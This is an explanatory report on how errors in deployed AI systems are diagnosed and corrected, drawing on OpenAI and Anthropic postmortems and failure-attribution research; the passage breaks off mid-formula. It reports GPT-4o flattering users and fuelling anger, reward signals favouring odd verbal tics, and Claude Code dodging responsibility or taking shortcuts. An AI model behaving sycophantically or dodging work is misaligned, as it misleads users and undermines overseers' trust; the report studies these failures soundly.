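# Finding and Correcting the Causes of Errors in Deployed AI Systems

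## What does it mean to diagnose and to correct an AI error?

AI systems used as customer-service chatbots, coding assistants, driverless taxis and parts of medical devices all sometimes produce wrong or harmful results. Diagnosing such a result means finding the defect that caused it. Correcting it means changing the system so that the result stops recurring, without breaking something that worked before. Both tasks are much older than AI, and most of their vocabulary comes from software and hardware engineering.

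In an invented example, a shop that sells kitchen equipment cuts its refund period from 60 days to 30 in March and puts a new policy page on its website. Its chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, which the shop rents from a developer. When a customer asks something, software around the model searches the shop's documents, adds the best matches to the model's input and sends back the reply. In June a customer asks whether she can still return a mixer after 45 days, and the chatbot says she can because the shop accepts returns for 60 days. She posts the mixer back and the shop refuses the refund. Nobody had removed the old policy page from the document store, and the search ranked it above the new one for her wording.

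The case is realistic. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The model presents the procedure as current and a technician follows it, although no single component seems to have failed. The paper also cites Air Canada's chatbot, which misinformed a customer about bereavement fares.

### Fault, error and failure

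*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error". In the shop, the stale page is the fault, the stale text in the model's input is the error, and the wrong reply is the failure. The fault was dormant from March until a question with the right wording activated it. The words "adjudged or hypothesized" matter because a cause is a conclusion that somebody reaches, and it may be wrong.

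Other standards define the same terms differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows the ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 vocabulary, in which an error can be a human action and a fault is the manifestation of an error in software. Under these definitions, the error is the employee forgetting to delete the page, and it comes before the fault. The labels also depend on where one draws the system's boundary. In *An Introduction to Dependability*, Patterson (2002) gives the example of a disk that cannot read a sector. The disk has failed, but for the storage array containing it, this is only a fault, which the array may repair. Likewise, the stale page is a failure for the team that maintains the documents and a fault for the team that runs the chatbot.

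Plainer words avoid most of this trouble. An *error* is a wrong or harmful output or action, which Avižienis and colleagues would call a failure. A *cause* is the defect that produces errors. A *mitigation* stops or hides the errors but leaves their cause in place. For example, the shop could add a line about the 30-day limit to the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives before each customer's message. A *root-cause repair* removes the cause, here by taking the old page out of the document store.

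### From noticing to checking the repair

**Detection.** Someone has to notice the error. The wrong reply was polite, grammatical and quick, and a customer who returned her goods within 30 days would never have learned that the rule was wrong. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) separates loud failures, such as crashes and server errors, from silent ones, which return the web's code for success and pass every health check. The evidence for its claim that silent failures are the most severe is weak, because it catalogues only five cases and Pandey and Singh work for a vendor in this field. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a larger sample, drawn from bug reports in four open-source projects for AI agents, systems in which a model works through a task by calling tools. The sample contains 255 bugs that arose between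 the model and its *harness*, the software that builds the model's prompts, stores its context and runs its tools. Silent errors were the largest group, with 108. That figure probably understates the problem, because people don't report errors they haven't noticed.

**Triage.** Next, someone decides which team owns the problem. The shop's service desk sends the complaint to the model's developer, who answers that the model repeated what its input contained. The web team correctly answers that the new page is accurate. No team owns the document store. In the sample of Chen and colleagues, project developers engaged with 116 of the 255 bugs (46%) without settling where to make the repair. They merged a change to the harness in 62 cases (24%) and blamed the model in 39 (15%). When a user suggested that OpenAI's coding agent Codex should check a file's version before overwriting it, an OpenAI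 developer replied, "This needs to be addressed at the model level." Open disagreement of this kind was rare (19 cases).

Suppose the complaint does reach an engineer. The model took the rule from a stale page, but she reads the reply, draws the plausible conclusion that the model made the rule up, and files the error under known weaknesses of language models. To diagnose the error correctly, she needs the exact text that the model received for that reply, and that text is lost if the shop does not log it.

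The shop mitigates the error by adding an instruction about the 30-day limit to the system prompt, and replies about the limit improve. But the old pasted page also contains outdated terms for gift cards and sale items, and the chatbot keeps quoting those. The model may also sometimes follow the page instead of the instruction, and then some replies about the 30-day limit are still wrong.

A repair can fail even when the cause of the error is known. For example, a technician might delete the page with the wrong rule from the website's folder while the search index keeps its own copy, so customers still get the wrong rule.

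**Verification.** After a second attempt, the technician asks the customer's question once, gets "30 days" and closes the ticket. If the wrong answer had been appearing in one reply out of ten, a single test would pass nine times in ten even if the error remained. He would need 29 correct replies in a row to bring the chance of missing the error below 5%, since 0.9 to the power of 29 is about 0.047. He should also test other questions to check for a *regression*, something that worked before the change and fails after it. For example, if the old page was the only one with the warranty terms, deleting it has caused a regression. Pan and colleagues advise engineers to retest the affected parts after any change to a prompt, policy, model or tool, because evidence from the old configuration may no longer hold.

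In practice mitigation often comes before diagnosis, since customers are waiting, and companies time the stages separately.

### Where a cause can sit

The same wrong sentence about refunds could have come from any of seven layers.

| Layer | A defect there that would produce "60 days" | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, the text the model learned from | Many web pages with 60-day policies, including the shop's old site | The model's developer |
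| Reward signal, the scores that steer training towards preferred answers | Higher scores for generous-sounding replies | The model's developer |
| Weights, the numbers that training adjusts | A new model version that follows instructions less closely | The developer, or anyone if the developer publishes them |
| System prompt | A forgotten line with the old rule | Whoever wrote it, here the shop |
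| Harness | Software that shortens long inputs and drops the new page | Whoever built it: the shop or a supplier |
| Retrieved documents | The stale page | The shop |
| Serving hardware and software | A routing change that sends some requests to a weaker model | Whoever runs the servers, usually the developer or a cloud company |

Pandey and Singh separate the layers of their own scheme where the mechanism, the suitable remedy and the responsible owner change, which is why a list like this helps with triage. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) provides a finer list. It collected 13,602 documented faults from 40 systems, analysed 385 of them closely, and identified 34 types of fault and 12 categories of root cause.

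An investigator's position determines how far down the table they can look. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, distinguish three positions. The model's owner has *white-box* access to weights, training data and the training process. A firm that deploys somebody else's model typically has *grey-box* access to logs, prompts, stored documents and records of tool calls. A regulator or other outsider often has *black-box* access, to inputs and outputs only. In their hypothetical example, a financial assistant starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer can link the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The deploying firm can show that its stored documents alone do not reproduce the behaviour. The regulator can show that the harm is systematic but cannot tell whether it comes from the model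 or from the material the model was reading. They conclude that the party that first suffers from an incident often cannot get the evidence that would best explain it.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) had made a similar argument about audits. Someone who can only send queries cannot tell which subsystems exist, and so cannot test an output filter separately from the model behind it. But the paper draws one boundary differently, by counting training data and documentation as "outside-the-box" access, which does not come with the weights. An investigator with only the weights could study a bad behaviour in detail and still not know which data produced it.

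The defect was in a layer that the shop controls, so the shop can remove the old page, repeat the question and see whether the error goes away. If the developer had instead replaced the model overnight, the shop would have seen only that replies had changed. It could not have proved that the model was replaced because, according to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, the field still lacks a verifiable record that ties a given output to a given model version.

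### Why there is no stack trace

When a conventional program crashes, it usually prints a stack trace, a list of the functions that were running at that moment, often with line numbers, which gives the programmer a place to start. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that an agent can fail silently, and that an early bad decision may have visible consequences only many steps later. An agent's closest equivalent to an execution trace is its *trajectory*, the recorded sequence of its reasoning, tool calls and results. Trajectories often exceed 40 steps when an agent works on a software problem, and the longest pass 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them irrelevant to any given failure. Nothing in a trajectory marks the bad step, either. In the shop's log, the search returned a page and the model quoted it accurately, so every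 step succeeded.

Ordinary software also has silent and intermittent bugs. Avižienis and colleagues wrote in 2004 that most of the development faults left in large programs are hard to reproduce. But a programmer who suspects such a bug can still read the code and search for the line that causes it, such as one where someone typed the wrong number. A model's weights contain no such line, because the behaviour came from training and nobody wrote it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, gives the example of a threatening prompt that gets past a safeguard. Testing from outside finds the prompt but doesn't show why the safeguard failed or which components were responsible.

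Outputs also vary between runs. A language model normally picks each next token at random, weighted by probability, and replies differ even when the operator turns this randomness off. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the remaining variation mainly to server load. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a group affects the order in which the chips add up rounded numbers, which slightly changes the sum. According to a summary of the article on OpenAI's developer forum, one prompt run 1,000 times produced 80 different completions on standard serving software and only one after Thinking Machines' fix. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that one small reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9% with the number and type of chips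 and the size of the groups. So the shop's engineer may repeat the customer's exact question, get the right answer and decide that there is nothing to repair.

Finally, a wrong answer raises no alarm, because the software has no way to detect the error. Testers call a way of telling right output from wrong an *oracle*. Huo and colleagues note that for agents many different answers can be equally acceptable, so comparing output with one expected answer does not work. "30 days", "a month" and "sorry, that period is over" are all good replies to the customer with the mixer. The shop could still write a check for its refund rule, but a check for advice on which mixer to buy would be much harder to write.

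### Systematic and scattered errors

A *systematic* error recurs because it has a single persistent cause. The stale page misleads customers who ask different questions, and removing it helps all of them. An error is *scattered* if no one can find a cause it shares with other errors. If the chatbot once writes "13 days" for "30 days" and no one can find a cause, the shop has nothing to delete and can only add checks or look for a model that makes fewer errors.

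Errors that appear irregularly can still share a cause. Avižienis and colleagues classify faults by whether people can reproduce them at will, and separately by whether they share a common cause. The stale page shows why these classifications need to be separate. The page is always there, but only some wordings bring it up, so an engineer could easily mistake the errors it causes for random ones.

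Grouping errors by appearance can also mislead by putting different causes under one label. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) distinguishes observed failures, the labels researchers give them, and the underlying failure modes, which nobody observes directly. The label "wrong refund period" would cover both the stale page and the slip with "13". *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), which studies silent failures in one running agent system, reports a practical case of misleading grouping. A human operator and an AI collaborator first sorted the failures by the job in which they occurred, but dropped that scheme because the same mechanism kept turning up in unrelated jobs. For example, a single scanner for one bad coding habit protected every job. No independent annotator checked their classes.

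Whether the cause of an error can be found also depends on who is looking. A shop that sees three odd replies a month may consider them unrelated, while the developer, who has logs from thousands of shops, might recognize a single defect.

### Diagnosability and explainability

*Diagnosability* is how reliably, quickly and cheaply someone can find the cause of an error. *Explainability* is a different property, the ability to give a user reasons for one output. Casper and colleagues note that people in the European Union who are harmed by automated decisions may have a right to an explanation. If the customer asks the chatbot why she can return the mixer, it may answer that the shop's policy allows 60 days and link to the old page. This is quite a good explanation because it identifies the source accurately and she can use it in her dispute with the shop. But it doesn't show that a newer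 page exists or that the search ranked it lower. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out more generally that explanation techniques are usually designed to account for a model's behaviour or a single prediction, whereas an investigator has to reconstruct a particular past incident from preserved evidence.

Explanations can also attribute an error to the wrong part of the system. Pan and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its conclusion. The technician who deletes the old page and sees the error disappear over 29 repeated questions has good evidence of the cause, even without knowing what happened inside the model.

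*Correctability* is how reliably, quickly and cheaply someone can stop an error from recurring without creating new ones. It can also differ from diagnosability. The shop could stop the wrong refund answers without finding the old page, by making the chatbot reply to every refund question with a link to the current policy. If its tests showed that the errors began with the developer's new model version, the shop would know the source but could do little except wait for the developer or rent a different model.

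## How have AI companies traced failures in their products to a cause?

A model's developer can inspect more layers of a system than anyone else, so its investigations show how well diagnosis can work under good conditions. Developers occasionally publish a *postmortem*, a written account of a failure, its cause and the changes they made afterwards. Two postmortems by OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and two by Anthropic, which makes Claude, are detailed enough for an outsider to follow the reasoning. The defects they describe were in reward signals, a harness and its system prompt, and serving software.

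### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, after OpenAI had launched GPT-5.1, ChatGPT users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar in conversation. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), staff then began checking for particular verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in the model's replies asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

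The investigators were not especially alarmed by this. Many model defects lower a test score or make a training measurement jump, which points to a particular change, but this habit did neither. A single "little goblin" in a reply was harmless, and the word was still rare after its use rose by 175%.

A few months later, users and staff noticed a much bigger rise with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where in its traffic the words occurred. "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of the traffic. If the model had merely picked up a trend from the internet, the word should have been spread more evenly.

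The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, which explained part of the pattern. But the pattern had grown from one model version to the next, so OpenAI suspected training. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI used its coding agent Codex to compare answers from this stage that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Comparing answers to the same task matters because some topics, such as fantasy games, might call for those words anyway.

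The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet goblins also turned up without it. OpenAI therefore tracked the words over the course of training with and without the prompt, and found that they increased by nearly the same relative proportion in both cases. The company concluded that the style had transferred to responses without the prompt. It also proposed that the habit could reinforce itself, because the model produces more creature metaphors when they score well, and some of those outputs go into the example answers on which the company later trains models. A search of the example answers for the next model, GPT-5.5, found many with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

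The evidence that the reward signal was biased is good, but the evidence for transfer is weaker because it depends on two rates that rose together. Training a model without the Nerdy reward and counting its mentions of goblins would have tested transfer more directly, but OpenAI reports no such run.

After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins and other creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward signal that had encouraged the habit and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy option. Employees noticed at once when they tested it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction that suppresses the habit but does not remove it from the model's weights.

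### Three changes to Claude Code

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported that it had become worse. Unlike the goblins, this problem had no single cause or easily searchable symptom. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes complaints that Claude ignored instructions, took inappropriate shortcuts and made more mistakes in complex work. Users also suspected that Anthropic was secretly weakening the model to save computing power, which a spokesperson denied.

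Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traces complaints about Claude Code's quality to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | In force (2026) | Affected use | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 at the default setting | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
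| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, in sessions left idle for over an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Instruction limiting the length of replies | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

Claude's effort setting controls how much reasoning it writes out before it answers. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because Opus 4.6 at high effort sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster. Users could change the setting back, and Anthropic added several notices to tell them so, but most kept the default. The company reversed the change after users said they preferred better answers by default and would choose lower effort themselves for simple tasks.

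Claude normally receives its earlier reasoning at each turn of a conversation, so it has a record of why it made its edits. Anthropic keeps the conversation's text in a temporary cache to make repeated requests cheaper, and clears it after a period of inactivity. When a user came back after more than an hour, the whole conversation therefore had to be processed again. To make that restart cheaper, Anthropic's engineers decided to delete the old reasoning once, when the user returned. The reasoning bug was a coding mistake that made the software delete it again at every later turn of the session, so Claude went on editing files while the record of its reasons kept disappearing. The deletions also meant that later requests no longer matched the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users' usage limits drained faster than expected, which had seemed to be a separate problem.

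The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The mistake involved the interaction of three systems (Claude Code's handling of context, Anthropic's interface for requests, and the reasoning feature), so a reviewer looking at only one of them could miss it. Anthropic later ran its review tool on the faulty code again. With the other relevant code repositories attached, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. Quick test sessions also missed the symptom because it appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. Many staff used an internal version rather than the public one. An internal experiment with message queues made the bug harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic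 needed more than a week to discover and confirm the cause.

The length limit came with Opus 4.7, a model that tends to write a lot. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt telling it to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of tests each time, a method called *ablation*. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic immediately withdrew the instruction. The company gives no margin of error, and a single lower score among many could be due to chance, though the drop in both models makes that less likely.

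To users, the changes looked like one general decline because each affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule. On the same day in early April, one programmer could get shallow answers and another a forgetful agent, while a third, who set effort to high and never left a session idle, could have no problems. Restoring the effort default on April 7 did not help people whose sessions were still losing their reasoning, so a correct fix could seem to have failed. Anthropic then added the length limit six days after fixing the reasoning bug, just as the earlier complaints should have faded. The company had begun investigating reports in early March, but at first it could not distinguish them from the usual variation in user feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems.

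Anthropic had undone all three changes by April 20. It also reset every subscriber's usage limits. It promised to have more of its staff use the public version, run a broad set of tests on each model for every system prompt change, and introduce risky changes gradually.

### What a customer found in her logs

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, who posted it on the code-sharing site GitHub in the first half of April. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes her as writing that her team had "data mined months of logs" and had seen a decline since February. Claude wrote the analysis that accompanied her complaint. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, from another GitHub user, benvanik (2026), appears to contain the same analysis. It covers 6,852 sessions, 234,760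 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning between January 30 and April 1, and TechRadar attributes matching counts to Laurenzo. The logs seem to come from a single engineer.

Laurenzo's analysis found that Claude read 6.6 files for every file it edited from January 30 to February 12, but only 2.0 from March 8 to 23. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and user interruptions rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per 1,000 tool calls. Laurenzo was right that the product had become worse, though Anthropic's own tests were not reproducing the problem at the time. She was also right that reasoning mattered, since two of Anthropic's three changes reduced the amount of reasoning available to the model. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) wrote in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the complaints were "grounded in real problems", which lay in the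 harness and not in the models.

Anthropic disputed her explanation. In early March Claude Code had begun hiding the model's reasoning from users, and the analysis linked the decline to that change. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied in the Hacker News thread *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates* that the change only hid the reasoning and did not shorten it. The analysis's own data support him on this point. Each block of reasoning carries a coded signature, and in 7,146 blocks where both were visible, the signature's length had a correlation of 0.971 with the length of the reasoning. Estimated from signature length, the median block had already fallen from about 2,200 characters up to February 8 to 720 in late February, before the reasoning was hidden. It was 560 in the first days of March and 600 after March 12, by which time all reasoning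 was hidden.

The same numbers suggest that another cause may have contributed, however, because most of the estimated fall, and much of the fall in files read per edit, came in February, before the first of the three changes Anthropic blamed. According to Nolan's article, Cherny said that Opus 4.6 had introduced "adaptive thinking" in early February, which lets the model decide how much to reason about each task. When a Hacker News user sent in transcripts from sessions already running at high effort, Cherny, posting as bcherny, found that the turns in which Claude had made up facts contained no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He said his team was investigating with the people who build the model, and gave users a setting to switch the feature off. The postmortem does not list adaptive thinking as a cause.

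Part of the decline could also reflect a change in the customer's own work. In early March the engineer went from running one to three sessions at once to running five to ten or more, across ten projects. Claude had also deleted most of the January logs, leaving about two weeks for comparison. One of the most quoted figures is that a script for catching Claude giving up early or dodging responsibility fired 173 times in the 17 days after March 8 and never before. But the engineer wrote the script because the behaviour had begun, so the lack of earlier detections means little unless he also ran it over the older logs. The analysis also infers from hourly figures that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy. Some of those hours contain as few as 13 blocks, and Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models.

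Other complaints remained unresolved. InfoQ (2026) reported that Reddit users criticized the postmortem for not mentioning Claude Code's practice of handing subtasks to Haiku, a cheaper model. Fortune (2026) reported that users had felt "gaslit" by the company's first responses. A software consultant pointed out in LeadDev that the postmortem appeared roughly seven weeks after the first change shipped.

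### Anthropic's serving bugs of 2025

Anthropic had faced a similar problem the year before, when users began to report worse responses from Claude in early August 2025. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company could not at first tell these reports from normal variation either. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and found three bugs in the software that runs the model.

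The earliest was a routing error. From August 5, about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs and got worse answers. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which unexpectedly caused more misrouting. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Even a small error rate can reach many users, since a person who sends 45 requests, each with an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, has a 30% chance of at least one error. The actual requests were not independent, because a wrong server that had answered someone tended to get their follow-up messages too. As a result, a few users got worse answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong.

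Then, on August 25, Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a few Thai or Chinese characters, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The error affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

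The remaining bug had a history going back to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers noticed that the software that picks each next token from among the most likely ones sometimes dropped the most probable one, and added a workaround. In August 2025 they found what they took to be the root cause. Some parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens first. The engineers corrected this and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a defect in the shortcut that the chips used to find the most likely tokens quickly. For certain group sizes and model configurations, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results.

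The investigators received reports of different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, which together looked like random degradation. Their tests did not show the decline, partly because Claude often still reaches the right answer after an isolated mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so even the developer often could not see the failing examples. Complaints jumped on August 29, but nobody immediately connected them with the routine change made that day. The token-selection bug also appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, including whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on.

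Anthropic gives less detail about the comparisons that identified the cause of each bug than OpenAI does about the goblins. For the token selection bug, Anthropic's engineers wrote a small program that reproduced the fault on TPUs, then ran the same code on ordinary processors, where it gave correct results. This showed that the defect was in the TPU software, not in the model. For the other two bugs, the company says only that specific examples and patterns in users' reports helped isolate them.

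Anthropic rolled back the corrupting configuration on September 2 and began deploying the routing fix on September 4. It withdrew the token-selection change from Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and from Opus 3 on September 12, after reading user reports consistent with the bug. In the company's public status log, *Model output quality* (2025), the entry adding Opus 3 appeared only ten minutes before the one announcing that the company had found the root causes. Anthropic also replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact but somewhat slower method.

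Anthropic never reproduced the token-selection bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled the change back there as a precaution. Whether the bug harmed Sonnet 4 users is still unknown. Anthropic also promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on its live systems. Seven months later, it again could not at first distinguish complaints about a real fault from ordinary ones. It could immediately confirm that the serving layer was sound, which it could not do in August 2025, but its checks had missed problems in the harness.

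### OpenAI's flattering update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the first sign of the problem came before the launch, when some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

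Some testers were uneasy about the new version, but OpenAI's measurements were positive. The standard tests looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in an *A/B test*, which gives it to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. None of the tests before launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The testers did not name sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI's managers had to choose between vague unease and positive results, and they launched, which they later called "the wrong call". An A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because many people like flattery and give it a thumbs-up, which counts in the new version's favour.

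OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it started a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this without knowing which part of the update was at fault, because comparing the new version with the old one was enough to show that the update was responsible.

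OpenAI's explanation for the sycophancy of its GPT‑4o update is tentative. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably favoured agreeable answers. It also saw memory make the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so in general. In an earlier, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had said that it focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI calls its fuller account an "early assessment" and reports no test in which it removed one of the changes and trained again.

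OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its pre-launch checks and said it would block launches over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even when the metrics looked good.

### Splitting traffic and removing changes

The investigators relied on two kinds of comparison. One is *segmentation*, which means dividing the traffic by some property, such as the chosen personality, the model or the type of server, and comparing how often the error occurs in each part. This reveals defects that affect too little of the traffic to show in the overall average. Suppose a bug affects 0.8% of requests and lowers the share of correct answers among them from 60% to 40%. The overall share falls from 60% to 59.84%, a change too small to notice in a test with 1,000 questions, which has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. If the engineers test only the affected requests, 100 questions are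 enough to detect the 20-point fall.

The hard part is knowing how to divide the data. OpenAI had recorded the personality setting, so the goblins were easy to trace once someone looked. Nobody at Anthropic was comparing sessions that had been idle for an hour with those that had not, because they had no reason to until they had nearly found the bug. Customers are even worse off because they cannot see which server answered them or whether they are part of an experiment. Laurenzo's team could only divide its logs by date and look for events on the same dates. This led them to the change in display, which was visible and happened at nearly the same time but probably did not cause the problem.

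When an error is concentrated in one segment, investigators know where to look, but they need a further test to find the cause. Nerdy users might just have asked about fantasy novels more often, and OpenAI identified the reward signal as the likely cause only after comparing answers to the same task.

The other comparison is ablation, or removing one change at a time. It can reveal harmful combinations that companies miss when they test each change alone, as they commonly do before a launch. Suppose a model scores 70 on a test, changes A and B each raise the score to 71 when added alone, and the two together lower it to 66. Both changes would pass if tested separately, but removing A from the finished version raises the score from 66 to 71, which exposes the problem with the combination. Similarly, OpenAI's account of sycophancy says that the separate changes had "looked beneficial individually",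 and Anthropic says that its length limit did harm "in combination with other prompt changes". Ablation can miss a cause when either of two defects is enough to spoil an answer, because removing only one makes no difference. An engineer may then wrongly conclude that the removed defect was harmless.

Removing a suspected cause to test it takes much more work in some layers of a system than in others. Deleting a line from a system prompt requires one more round of tests, while deleting a reward signal requires retraining the model. This is probably why Anthropic could tie a 3% drop to a single instruction, while OpenAI, in both its cases, had to infer the cause from correlations and from the scores that reward signals gave existing answers.

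### Who noticed first, and which failures become public

Users complained before any internal alarm in both of Anthropic's cases and at the start of the goblin problem. Some testers had doubts about GPT-4o, but the tests showed no problem, and it took two days of public use to settle the matter. Employees were the first to spot the goblins in GPT-5.5, though by then they knew what to look for. Users understandably often notice problems first, because they leave sessions open over lunch, run many agents at once and bring the model their personal troubles, and few test sets include any of this. But user reports are a slow and noisy signal. Anthropic began looking into the Claude Code complaints in early March and still took until April 10 to fix a bug it had introduced on March 26.

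This pattern may partly reflect what companies choose to publish. A company has little reason to write about a defect that engineers catch before release, since it causes no outcry, so published failures tend to be ones that customers found. Anthropic states in its 2025 postmortem that it does not usually share this much detail about its infrastructure, and that the scope and complexity of the bugs justified an exception. OpenAI published its first post on sycophancy when the flattery was already big news. Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, found the post more notable for existing than for its "relatively thin" content, and said that several journalists had already contacted him about the problem. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's longer account to a good report on a service outage. Anthropic declined to answer Nolan's specific questions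 on the record nine days before it published its explanation of the Claude Code decline. The goblins are the exception, since they were mostly harmless and made an entertaining story.

Companies also investigate themselves and decide what goes into their postmortems, and outsiders rarely have the data to check them. Laurenzo's logs are a partial exception, and they suggest a decline in February that none of Anthropic's three causes accounts for. The published cases also favour investigations that ended with an answer, because a company that looked into complaints for months and found nothing would have little to publish. These four postmortems therefore don't show how often such investigations succeed.

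## How reliably can the step at which an AI agent went wrong be found?

OpenAI and Anthropic traced their defects by comparing large numbers of responses. An engineer whose agent has failed at one task often has only a single trajectory in which to find the step that caused the failure. Researchers call finding that step *failure attribution*, and doing it by hand is slow. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), In, Kim and colleagues had three experts read 289 failed runs. Each expert spent about 31 minutes on each run of the longer kind, which had 33 steps on average. Researchers have therefore tried to use language models to do the reading.

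### The task and its two scores

A run has n steps, and at each step one agent acts, for example by searching, calculating or passing on an instruction. *RECAST* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls step t a decisive error if the task would succeed with the action at t replaced by a correct one that was possible at that point. The steps before t stay the same, and the system continues from the replaced action. The step to find, e, is the earliest decisive error in the run.

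Suppose the kitchen equipment shop asks its system of three agents to refund twelve customers for a recalled mixer that cost €249.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Divides the task between the other two agents |
| 2 | Researcher | Opens the price file, which lists the mixer at 24900 in a column headed "cents" |
| 3 | Researcher | Reports the price as €24,900 |
| 4 | Researcher | Multiplies by twelve and reports a total of €298,800 |
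| 5 | Planner | Forwards the total to the Clerk |
| 6 | Clerk | Prepares a payment of €298,800 |
| 7 | Clerk | Submits the payment, which the bank's software rejects because the limit is €10,000 |
| 8 | Planner | Reports that the refunds have failed |

The run visibly failed at step 7, but by then the Clerk had no correct amount to submit. If the Researcher had reported €249 at step 3, the total would have been €2,988 and the payment would have gone through. A correct total at step 4 would also have made the run succeed, but step 3 came first, so e = 3.

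Let p be the step that a person or a model names, and A(t) the agent that acted at step t. Over N failed runs, the two usual scores are:

Step accuracy = (number of runs in which p = e) ÷ N

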